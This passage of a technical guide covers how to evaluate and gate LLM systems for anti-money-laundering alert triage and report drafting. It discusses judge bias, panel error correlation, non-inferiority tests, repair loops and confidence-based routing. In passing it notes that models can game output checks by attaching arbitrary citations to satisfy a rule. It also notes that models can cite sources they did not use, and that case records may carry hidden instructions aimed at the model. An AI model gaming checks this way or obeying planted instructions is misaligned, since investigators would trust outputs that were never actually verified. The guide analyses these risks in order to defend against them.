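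A judge may also favour a summary because it is longer. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons, and afterwards the slightly longer one won 57%. Some of the wins in the first comparison may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more. *PRIMEAPE* allows for this by using human preferences as the baseline. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. A bank has to measure this preference in the judge it uses. Otherwise it may release a system that pads its narratives and gives investigators more to read than they need.

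The third bias is a judge's preference for its own answers or those of related models, for which the evidence is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, reports self-preference in every judge tested. The preference varied widely in size, and answer order did not explain it. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Self-preference is hard to measure partly because a judge may rank its own answer first when that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines preference within model families, stresses adjusting for quality. The medical study did so by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave that answer. When a bank compares a candidate from one developer with a current system from another, it should use a judge from neither, or at least check the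 verdicts against investigators'.

### Whether a panel of judges helps

If one judge is biased, several judges from different companies might cancel out each other's errors. This works only if they err on different cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if r is 0, and as one if r is 1. The table gives results for groups of judges on the same 400 pairs of answers.

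| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their vote was about one percentage point more accurate than the average model. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the vote was 68% accurate, compared with 71% for the average model. Adding weaker models brought more independent information, but on the 400 pairs the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models.

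Kohli (2026) reached a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine older models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Its best member roughly matched it on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli used the correct answers to pick the best member, which somewhat overstates its performance. A greater concern for a release gate is that when all nine models agreed on the first dataset, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

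Judges can also make the same mistake because of the text and rules the bank gives them. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search company filings for debt covenants, the conditions a borrower promises its lenders it will meet. All four read the same extracts under the same rules. About 5% of the filings in which none of them found a numerical threshold did contain one. Language models that Gun gave the full text found 16 such misses in the main sample. All 16 came from the shared rules, such as which passages the software had selected, rather than from a model overlooking a clause it had been given and asked to find.

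An AML panel has the same weakness if every judge reads the same case summary and rubric. Naik and colleagues send an item to a person when judges disagree or report low confidence. This is worth doing, but a shared error produces no disagreement, so investigators should also read a random sample of the outputs that every judge passed. On this evidence, a bank with one well-tested judge gains little by adding two similar ones. If it does use a panel, it should treat the panel as a single judge and measure how often its verdict is wrong.

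### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

Once the bank knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the pass rate. The outputs that pass are the good ones the judge recognised plus the bad ones it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

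Suppose the judge passes 95% of 1,000 rationales, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.50. The true share of good rationales is then (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.49, or 91.8%. About 918 rationales are good, and the judge passes 909 of them. About 82 are bad, compared with the 50 that the judge fails, and it passes 41 of those 82.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. If investigators marked 200 good and 100 bad rationales to get those estimates, the 95% interval in this example would run from about 88% to 97%. It includes the uncorrected estimate of 95%, but its lower end is below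 90%, so a gate that requires at least 90% good rationales should not pass this system yet. Marking more rationales would narrow the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the formula with newer methods that get more precise estimates from the same labels.

The correction fails when the judge can barely tell good from bad, because the denominator approaches zero. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The coffee assistant's gate passed everything, so no correction could recover the true number of defects.

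Comparing two systems is riskier still, because the judge may be better at spotting one system's mistakes than the other's. Suppose the current system's raw pass rate is 93%, two points below the candidate's, but the judge has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.80 on the current system's rationales, perhaps because their errors are less smoothly written. The current system's true rate is then 0.73 / 0.77, or 94.8%, three points above the candidate's 91.8%. If the bank had used the candidate's error rates for both systems, the candidate would have seemed four points ahead.

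Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where an estimate corrected for judge error ranked two models in the wrong order. Both were small models answering biology questions, and one was truly 4.8 points more accurate. When the correction used the same judge error rates for both, it put the more accurate model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was barely better than chance at marking that model's answers. A different method, which used separate labels for each model, put the correct model ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. A bank comparing two systems should therefore have investigators mark a sample of outputs from each. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between the systems, or it marks either one poorly, the bank should rely on the investigators' marks instead.

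### The decision to promote

The fifth stage turns all these results into a decision, so it can't catch anything the earlier stages failed to measure. Naik and colleagues give no thresholds for it, but Maiorano does, and followed a gate with three possible outcomes through 38 test runs of the marketing assistant. A version goes forward if it meets all five targets (task success, context, speed, safety and citation of evidence), waits for human review if it narrowly misses one, and is rejected if it falls below 70% of any target.

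The gate promoted 36 runs and rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any, against a target of 80%. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a field test, but the test is weak. The rejected runs were the first two in the series and failed in the same way. The study also used the gate's own criteria both to define those runs as severe failures and to judge the promoted versions sound. It does support having several targets, since the rejected runs had perfect scores for task success and would have been promoted without the citation target.

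A fixed target doesn't show whether a new version is worse than the one it replaces. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by more than a tolerated margin, and passes it only if the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out such a test for prediction models. A common mistake is to conclude that two versions are equally good because an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. With few enough cases, that test will find none between almost any two systems. Naik and colleagues require a new judge to be non-inferior on high-risk case types but name no margin. The non-inferiority test also suits the triage system.

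The margin is a policy decision, and the bank should set it before seeing the results. With a margin of two points for false trade invoices, the bank will accept up to two more misses in every 100 such cases in return for the new version's benefits.

Both systems decide the same n suspicious cases. Let b be the number that only the current system caught, and c the number that only the candidate caught. The difference in recall is d = (c − b) / n, and its one-sided 95% lower bound is approximately

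d − 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The candidate passes if this bound is above minus the margin. Suppose a bank wants to move to a cheaper model and gets these invented results, with differences, bounds and margins in percentage points:

| Case type | Suspicious cases | Only current caught | Only candidate caught | Difference in recall | Lower bound | Margin | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
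| Structuring | 600 | 6 | 9 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 1 | Pass |
| Rapid movement through new accounts | 400 | 8 | 7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 2 | Pass |
| False trade invoices | 150 | 5 | 6 | +0.7 | −3.0 | 2 | Fail |
| Human trafficking | 100 | 8 | 1 | −7.0 | −11.8 | 1 | Fail |
| All types | 1,250 | 27 | 23 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 2 | Pass |

The new model would have passed a test on all cases together, which would have hidden a serious decline on trafficking. The two failures call for different responses. On false invoices the new model did slightly better, but 150 cases are too few to rule out a loss of more than two points. The bank would need about 500 cases to do so if the two systems kept differing at the same rate and performed equally well overall. On trafficking the new model missed eight cases that the current system caught and caught only one that the current system missed, so finding out why is more urgent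 than further testing.

The formula is unreliable when the two systems differ on only a handful of cases, so an exact method is safer. If they differed on none, the formula would give a lower bound of zero for any sample size, even ten cases. By the 3/n rule, a margin of one percentage point on trafficking requires about 300 cases, even if the candidate does no worse than the other system on any of them.

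The bank must also check false positives, because a candidate system can maintain its recall by escalating more cases. Suppose that, out of 2,000 harmless cases, the candidate alone escalated 70 and the current system alone escalated 50. The candidate's false positive rate is then one percentage point higher than the current system's, with an upper bound of 1.9 points, just within an allowed margin of two points.

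The bank therefore keeps the current system for false invoices and trafficking, and considers the new model only for structuring and rapid movement. Even for those two case types, the new model's rationales seem somewhat worse if the corrected rates of 91.8% and 94.8% apply, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. So the bank runs the new model alongside the current system on both, without acting on the new model's recommendations yet.

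Every candidate must also meet the fixed error limits in the validated quality envelope, because small losses can add up across releases that each pass such a test. If five releases in a row each lose one point of recall, all five stay within a two-point margin, but the fifth is five points worse than the version the bank started with.

### Shadow and canary release

In a shadow deployment, the candidate processes live alerts and the bank logs its outputs, but investigators see only the current system's outputs. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) justifies this step by noting that tests before release cannot fully predict how a system behaves in use. Live alerts have missing fields, late data and new products that the reference cases may lack. Where the two systems disagree, an investigator can decide the case without knowing which system gave which answer.

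Shadow running can't reveal a suspicious alert that both systems dismiss unless the bank samples the alerts they agree on. It also doesn't show how investigators will respond to the candidate's recommendations, because they haven't seen any.

A canary release lets the candidate handle a small share of live work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old version if results get worse. This is long enough to notice slow responses or broken formatting, but far too short to measure how often the candidate misses suspicious alerts. If a bank has 1,000 alerts a day and 2% are suspicious, a 5% canary handles 50 alerts a day, of which about one is suspicious. The bank would see about two suspicious cases in two days and would need about 300 days to collect 300. The evidence on recall therefore has to come mainly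 from the reference cases, where the bank can include as many suspicious alerts as it can find.

Customers' behaviour can also change during the trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to canary comparisons on shifting data. Comparing the candidate with the current system over the same days, on randomly assigned alerts, rather than with last month's results, removes most of this problem.

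If the canary trial goes badly, the bank has to restore the whole earlier system version, not just the old model. Restoring it does not reopen alerts that the candidate closed during the trial. An investigator has to reopen them, so the bank needs a list of those alerts from the first day.

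## Checks on each output

A version that passes the release gate will still get some live alerts wrong, so the bank checks each recommendation or draft before an investigator sees it. Because nobody yet knows the right answer to a live alert, these checks compare the output with the evidence the model received.

### The evidence bundle

In the triage design of Torres and colleagues, software first assembles an evidence bundle for the alert from the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases. It filters out material from the wrong customer or period, anything the user has no right to see, and, where possible, superseded policies, then ranks the rest by relevance. Each type of source has a quota so that, for example, a dozen near-identical past cases don't crowd out the customer's profile. Every item has an identifier,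 and the model may cite only those identifiers.

The model must cite at least one item in every paragraph of its rationale. It must also provide two lists, one of evidence that supports its recommendation and one of evidence that contradicts it or is missing, so that the investigator also sees the case against the recommendation. If the model recommends dismissal for the café owner, the first list might include a clean history, and the second might include three deposits just under $10,000 as contradicting evidence and recent till records as missing. Code can check that the second list exists, but not that it is complete.

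### One draft goes through the checks

Suppose the bundle contains the café's three deposits, T1 ($9,400), T2 ($9,700) and T3 ($9,200), and a customer profile, K1, with expected cash deposits of $12,000 a week. The model's first draft recommends "no action" because "the café deposited $27,300 between Monday and Friday (T1, T2, T4), which is consistent with its profile (K1)".

Code first repeats the format and label checks from the release gate. It then looks up each identifier in the bundle and compares the amounts and dates with the records, adding up the deposits itself instead of relying on the model's arithmetic.

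| Check | First draft | Feedback to the model | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | All fields present | None | All fields present |
| Label | "No action" | Use dismiss, monitor or escalate | Dismiss |
| Citations | T1, T2, T4, K1 | T4 is not in the bundle | T1, T2, T3, K1 |
| Amounts | $27,300 | T1, T2 and T3 add up to $28,300 | $28,300 |
| Dates | Monday to Friday | None | Monday to Friday |

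The software rejects the first draft, returns the feedback to the model and checks the new draft from the beginning. It does not change "no action" to "dismiss" itself, because "no action" could also mean "monitor". *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, excludes such silent corrections because they are guesses. It also separates a failed call, in which the model returns nothing usable, from an answer of "unclear", because a system outage could otherwise enter the file as a finding about the customer.

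Feedback works better when it explains how to fix the error. Handschuh and colleagues had a model write formal rules from policy sentences and returned the faulty ones with an error message. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message gave only the symbol the software had expected, and in all 10 when it explained how to correct the line. These were mostly syntax errors, for which a checker can identify the correct form, but no checker can identify the right recommendation for a live alert.

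The café's second draft passes every check but is still wrong. It cites K1 to support the claim "consistent with its profile", but K1 contradicts that claim, since the café deposited more than twice the cash its profile predicts. The checks miss the error because K1 is in the bundle and the claim contains no number for the code to compare. Handschuh and colleagues sort failures into six kinds and describe one of them, the plausible but wrong answer, as undetectable from the reply alone.

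### What valid citations and numbers leave open

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial text. Amount and date checks should catch wrong numbers and some wrong dates, but would miss a dropped "not", an invented cause, or a lost qualifier, as when "the customer may have sold a car" becomes "the customer sold a car".

A stricter check requires the model to copy the words it relies on, so that code can search for them in the source. In the café's case, the draft would have to quote the $12,000 figure beside the claim it contradicts, and an investigator would probably notice. But the check also rejects some correct outputs. Handschuh and colleagues found that, with a small open model, a strict quotation rule rejected correct values and reduced extraction accuracy from 60% to 45%. A bank therefore has to measure how many correct outputs each check rejects,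 as well as how many wrong ones it stops.

A second model can also judge whether the cited text supports each claim. *VeriCite* (Qian and Fan, 2025) runs such a model on a first answer before the system writes the final one. This improved citation quality across five open models and four datasets while keeping the answers about as accurate. A second model might well catch the café error, but it makes errors too, so it needs the same testing as an LLM judge at the release gate.

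Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may not have used it, a distinction that *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also draws. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited, left the original source in place, and asked again. In one dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, the model now cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14%). The rate was similar in a second Wikipedia dataset, 9% in a third and 3% on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker but moved its citation from his biography to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

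The models that banks use may do better than this one, but a rationale could cite the wrong transfer because it shares a few words with the right one. An identifier check and a word search would both pass that rationale.

Comparing an output with the bundle cannot reveal that the bundle is incomplete. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) tested an assistant for customer due diligence on about 10,000 synthetic customers. On questions that required tracing several links between customers and accounts, its answers scored 0.83 out of 1 for faithfulness to the retrieved material, but the software had retrieved only 46% of the relevant material. On questions about transactions, it had retrieved only 8%.

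Case files can also contain text that the person under investigation wrote, so Gabani counts instructions hidden in case records among the threats a bank should test for.

### Why repeated repair can produce wrong answers that pass

If a draft fails, the obvious response is to try again until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows why this stops helping. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the share of right drafts that pass the checks, and f the share of wrong drafts that pass. Among the drafts that pass, the share that are right is

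p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Suppose that on a difficult case type half the drafts are right, and the checks pass 95% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones. If every attempt has the same odds, 1,000 alerts turn out like this:

| Attempts allowed | Passes and is right | Passes and is wrong | Never passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 475 | 200 | 325 |
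| 2 | 629 | 265 | 106 |
| 3 | 680 | 286 | 34 |
| No limit | 704 | 296 | 0 |

In every row, about 70% of the passing drafts are right. Allowing only one attempt leaves the bank with 325 known failures. Unlimited attempts turn all 325 into passing drafts, but 96 of those are wrong and look just like the other recommendations.

In practice, alerts vary in difficulty, which makes later attempts less reliable. Easy alerts mostly pass on the first attempt, and the model tends to get the ones that need several attempts wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with computer programs that a model rewrote until they passed a set of tests. When faulty programs that passed did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weaker models, it could be zero when a faulty program did more harm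 than a correct one did good. A bank that automates dismissals is in a similar position because of the harm from wrongly dismissing an alert.

Targeted feedback can lead a model to correct a wrong total, but it can also help the model pass a check without fixing the problem. For example, a model told that a sentence lacks a citation can attach any identifier from the bundle. Extra checking models, like the judges on a panel, often make the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each marked correct by at least six of eight LLM judges. Wrong programs by more capable models were also more likely to pass fixed tests. A bank that upgrades its model should therefore measure again how well its checks catch errors, since the new model may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to catch.

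Few studies have measured repair loops in commercial products. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, evaluates a business assistant sold by his own company. Its software recalculates each spreadsheet the assistant edits, and a small, separately trained model compares the result with the task. This loop caught about a fifth of the faulty spreadsheets and repaired about three-quarters of those, rescuing 6 of 400 tasks. When the model that edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the loop rescued only two. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence for using a checker other than the model that wrote the output.

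The bank should therefore cap the number of attempts. Handschuh and colleagues also stop early if the same error message comes back twice. The routing rule then determines what happens to the alert.

### Changing a fact to see whether the decision follows

Counterfactual checks test whether a recommendation depends on the facts it cites. Torres and colleagues use two kinds. One changes a fact, for example by lowering a counterparty's risk rating, narrowing the time window or deleting a suspicious chain of transfers. The other removes or replaces a piece of evidence the model cited. After either change, the model reassesses the alert.

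The café's second draft recommends dismissal and cites the customer profile (K1) as its reason. If the software removes K1, the model should stop citing it and either change its recommendation or say that the expected takings are missing. If it still recommends dismissal with the same confidence, the profile was probably not the reason.

To generate changes of fact, the software extracts the main reasons from the rationale, and the model proposes a few small edits to them. Fixed rules discard impossible edits, such as negative amounts. A triage validator then scores the alert before and after each edit. The validator can be a set of rules that approximates the bank's policy, a small scoring model trained on labelled alerts, or both. The system accepts an edit only if the validator's score or outcome changes enough and the model's new rationale fits the altered facts. It then shows investigators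 the accepted edits as conditions that would change the recommendation.

A model can pass this test and still be consistently wrong. Suppose it treats deposits below three times a customer's expected takings as normal. It would dismiss the café alert if the profile listed expected takings of $12,000 a week and escalate it if the profile listed $3,000. Its decision would follow the evidence both times, but the threshold would be too lenient.

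### Results for the triage system

Torres and colleagues tested the full system on synthetic data from SynthAML and the simulator AMLSim. Where records had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%. They compared the system with simple rules, two conventional machine-learning models, and two reduced versions of the system itself. Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the bundle. Faithfulness measures whether the model stops citing a key piece of evidence after it is removed, and whether it adjusts its rationale or decision as expected.

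| Method | Precision | Recall | Escalation F1 | Citation validity | Faithfulness when evidence is removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and thresholds | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Model using summary figures for each alert | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Graph-learning model | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
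| Retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The graph-learning model, which uses the network of payments around an account, did much better than the language model alone. Retrieval accounted for most of the further improvement. Retrieval also reduced the rate of numerical inconsistencies from 11% to 6% and the rate of invented policy from 14% to 5%. The full system reduced these rates to 3% and 2%.

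The comparison with the language model alone is uneven, though, because that version was given only a summary of the alert and some transactions, without the customer profile, the policies or the past cases. It also had no retrieved bundle to cite, so its citation validity of 0.62 is hard to interpret.

It is less certain how much the counterfactual checks help triage. The F1 score rose by 0.03, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the figures come from the last 4,000 SynthAML alerts, with about 17% of them suspicious, each recall figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the two-point gain in recall could be due to chance. Torres and colleagues also describe no step in which a failed counterfactual check changes the recommendation, so it is unclear how the checks could have improved it.

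The larger gain in faithfulness is more plausible, because the checks target it directly, but the validator may have influenced the scores. In the full system, the validator helps select which edits to accept. It also determines which edits count towards the "flip rate", the share of alerts for which the system finds a small change that would alter the outcome. Part of the rise in that rate, from 0.41 to 0.58, may only reflect the system learning which edits the validator accepts. The paper doesn't say who or what determined the "expected" response when evidence was removed. If it was the validator, the 0.76 partly measures agreement with it. Investigators who had not seen the validator's scores could settle this by judging a sample of the altered cases.

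The verifier is supposed to reject every output that cites a non-existent item, yet citation validity reached only 0.98. Either some outputs went forward after failing the check, or validity was measured before the repair. A bank can improve on this by withholding any output with an invalid identifier.

Even if the recall of 0.75 is accurate, the system did not escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, though it may have marked some of them for monitoring. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the simple rules escalated 78 along with about 355 harmless ones, while the full system escalated 75 along with about 67 harmless ones. The full system would therefore give the bank a much smaller workload, but with three more misses per 100 suspicious alerts.

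That workload would grow on real alerts. If the test data had SynthAML's 17% base rate, the full system wrongly escalated about 14% of harmless alerts. At a base rate of 2%, the same error rates would reduce its precision from 53% to about 10%.

The synthetic data may also make retrieval look more useful than it is. In the simulator, the past cases available to the model can include notes generated from the simulator's own labels for laundering patterns, and the test cases come from the same simulator. A bank's archive contains investigators' notes of uneven quality and no such labels. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used, so another team can't repeat the test exactly. The results justify the next step they recommend, which is a trial on a bank's historical alerts before any live use.

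### The validation agent in Co-Investigator AI

Narratives need broader checks than triage recommendations because they contain more claims. Naik and colleagues' drafting system, Co-Investigator AI, has a component called the Compliance Validation Agent that reviews each narrative as soon as it is written. The agent compares amounts, date ranges, countries and customer identities with the original data. It uses fixed rules to find where the narrative differs from or leaves out findings from the components that detect suspicious patterns, and a language model to assess whether the account is coherent. It also checks that the narrative contains what the regulations require. Any problem goes to an investigator.

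The agent checks the narrative against some of the same sources the narrative draws on. If the country-risk component overlooks a transfer to a sanctioned jurisdiction, the narrative may omit it too, and comparing the narrative with that component's findings will show no discrepancy. Comparing the narrative with the original data could still reveal the omission, but only if the agent looks for transactions missing from the narrative as well as errors in those it mentions.

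Nobody has published the validation agent's error rate. The six investigators who tested the system rated its drafts and detection components on a scale of 1 to 5, but not the validation agent. Naik and colleagues divided the 3.06 rating for efficiency gains by five and described the result, 61%, as time saved. By that method, even the lowest possible rating would have counted as a 20% saving. A bank could test such an agent by planting known errors in finished narratives, then counting how many it flags and how often it objects to correct narratives.

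Some evidence from another task, invoice screening, suggests that fixed rules and a language model catch different errors. Handschuh and colleagues report on a hackathon project that screened 500 synthetic invoices, 200 legitimate and 300 that it should have blocked. With the language model alone, the system paid 178 of the 300, and with code checks alone it paid 89. When either could block a payment, it paid none of them, but it held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier run on another set, before the team had added some of the checks, the combined system paid 29 of 600 bad invoices.

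## Routing uncertain and disputed cases to investigators

When a recommendation still fails its checks after the last permitted attempt, the alert goes to an investigator. Most recommendations pass, but some of those are wrong, so the bank also has to decide which passing recommendations an investigator should review. This choice matters most for dismissals, because people rarely look at them again.

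### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an alert is suspicious, h the share of suspicious cases that an investigator misses, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. If the system closes the alert, the expected loss is pM. If an investigator reviews it, the bank pays R and still loses phM on average, because the investigator may miss the case too. Review is therefore worthwhile when R + phM is less than pM, which rearranges to

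p(1 − h)M > R

Suppose a review costs $50, a missed suspicious case costs $20,000 and investigators miss 20% of the suspicious cases they review. A review is then worth its cost if the probability p that an alert is suspicious exceeds 50 / (0.8 × 20,000), or about 0.3% (one in 320). If 2% of alerts are suspicious, the average alert's risk is more than six times this threshold. The bank should therefore review alerts by default and close without review only those it can show to be much safer than average.

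The threshold depends heavily on M, the cost of a miss, which nobody knows. At $2,000 per miss, the threshold is 3.1% and reviewing an average alert wastes money, whereas at $200,000 it is 0.03% and hardly any alert is safe enough to close. M should cover fines, remedial work and harm to people outside the bank, such as trafficking victims, even though that harm never appears in the bank's accounts.

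The team that pays for reviews benefits from a low M, the assumed cost of a miss, and so does a vendor selling automation, so neither should set it. The natural choice is whoever approves the monitoring thresholds. Independent validators can then challenge the proposed figure by comparing it with what the bank already does. For example, if investigators review every alert from a rule that finds one suspicious case in 1,000, the bank is acting as if a miss cost at least $62,500. M can differ by case type, but it only determines which cases investigators review. Once someone at the bank has reason to suspect a reportable crime, the duty to file does not depend on M.

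Reviewing even the riskiest alert achieves little if the file contains nothing that would help an investigator tell a suspicious case from a harmless one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking outputs by risk alone with ranking them by the likely benefit of review. When there were enough reviewers for 20% of the outputs, the two rankings did about equally well on exposure to wrong answers, but ranking by benefit left less risk after review. That result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

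### Signals and their calibration

Five kinds of signal can send a case to a person:

- low confidence stated by the model
- different answers when the same model runs several times
- disagreement between different models
- a failed output check
- a mandatory category, which goes to an investigator whatever the confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, a model might make 600 recommendations with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and another 400 with 70% confidence, of which 70% are right. Its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03.

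To route alerts, the bank needs scores that rank risky alerts above safe ones, as well as a low expected calibration error (ECE). A system that dismisses every alert with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 2% of alerts are risky, but every alert gets the same score, so investigators can't use the scores to choose which alerts to review.

The cost rule also requires very precise confidence values. If a model dismisses an alert with a calibrated confidence of 99%, the alert still has a 1% chance of being suspicious, which is three times the threshold in the example. Whole percentages are therefore too coarse for this decision. It is safer to use the stated confidence only to rank alerts, and to use reference cases to measure what share of alerts at each level are suspicious.

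Stated confidence is easy to collect, since the model only has to add a number to its answer, but its quality varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, but the spread in scores is a good reason to test the exact model the bank uses.

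Small models are a particular problem because, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), those with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

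Even a good confidence score can depend on how the prompt asks for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. When they compared each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence in about 95% of pairs, though one model made only nine errors and the other eight. When the researchers asked about the same answers with an equivalent prompt, the confidence scores for 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A bank that uses such a threshold to close 6,000 alerts a month could close a noticeably different set after a seemingly harmless edit to the prompt.

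Agreement across repeated runs did worse in the same test, at 77% to 79% of pairs. Three further runs all agreed with six of the 17 errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate. These models were right on only about half the science questions, so the error rate would not carry over to triage. But a model can repeat the same mistake across runs, so agreement shows that it is consistent, not that it is correct.

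*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) estimates an LLM judge's confidence by having it compare two texts five times, each time after showing it sample decisions by a different human annotator, and averaging the results. For GPT-4-turbo judging summaries, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.194 for stated confidence to 0.039. A bank could try the same method with decisions by five of its investigators.

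When different models disagree about an alert, it is reasonable to send it to an investigator, but their agreement is only weak evidence for closing it, or for passing an output at the release gate. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, against 27% to 38% expected by chance, though each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines disagreement within a panel of judges with other signs of error, such as whether small changes to the input alter the verdict, into a single score. The score identified some errors on which the panel had strongly agreed.

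The bank can measure how likely a draft is to be wrong after it fails or passes the checks, which the result alone does not show. In the earlier example of a difficult case type, 92% of the drafts that fail are wrong, as are 30% of those that pass. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a person needs to review the recommendation, but a pass does little to justify closing the alert.

Mandatory review categories are for cases where the bank shouldn't trust any score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review of AI agents' actions that are high-impact, irreversible or novel, among others. In triage, the equivalent is any case outside the range on which the model's quality has been validated, even if the model's confidence score is 99.9%.

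### How many alerts to close

In selective prediction, a system may decline to decide some cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk as its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk grows as the system accepts cases in which it is less confident. The table gives such a curve for an invented month with 10,000 alerts, 200 of them suspicious. The system ranks the alerts from safest to riskiest and closes them in that order.

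| Alerts closed | Coverage | Misses | Selective risk | Suspicious share of the last 2,000 closed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 60% | 12 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 60 | 0.75% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 200 | 2% | 7% |

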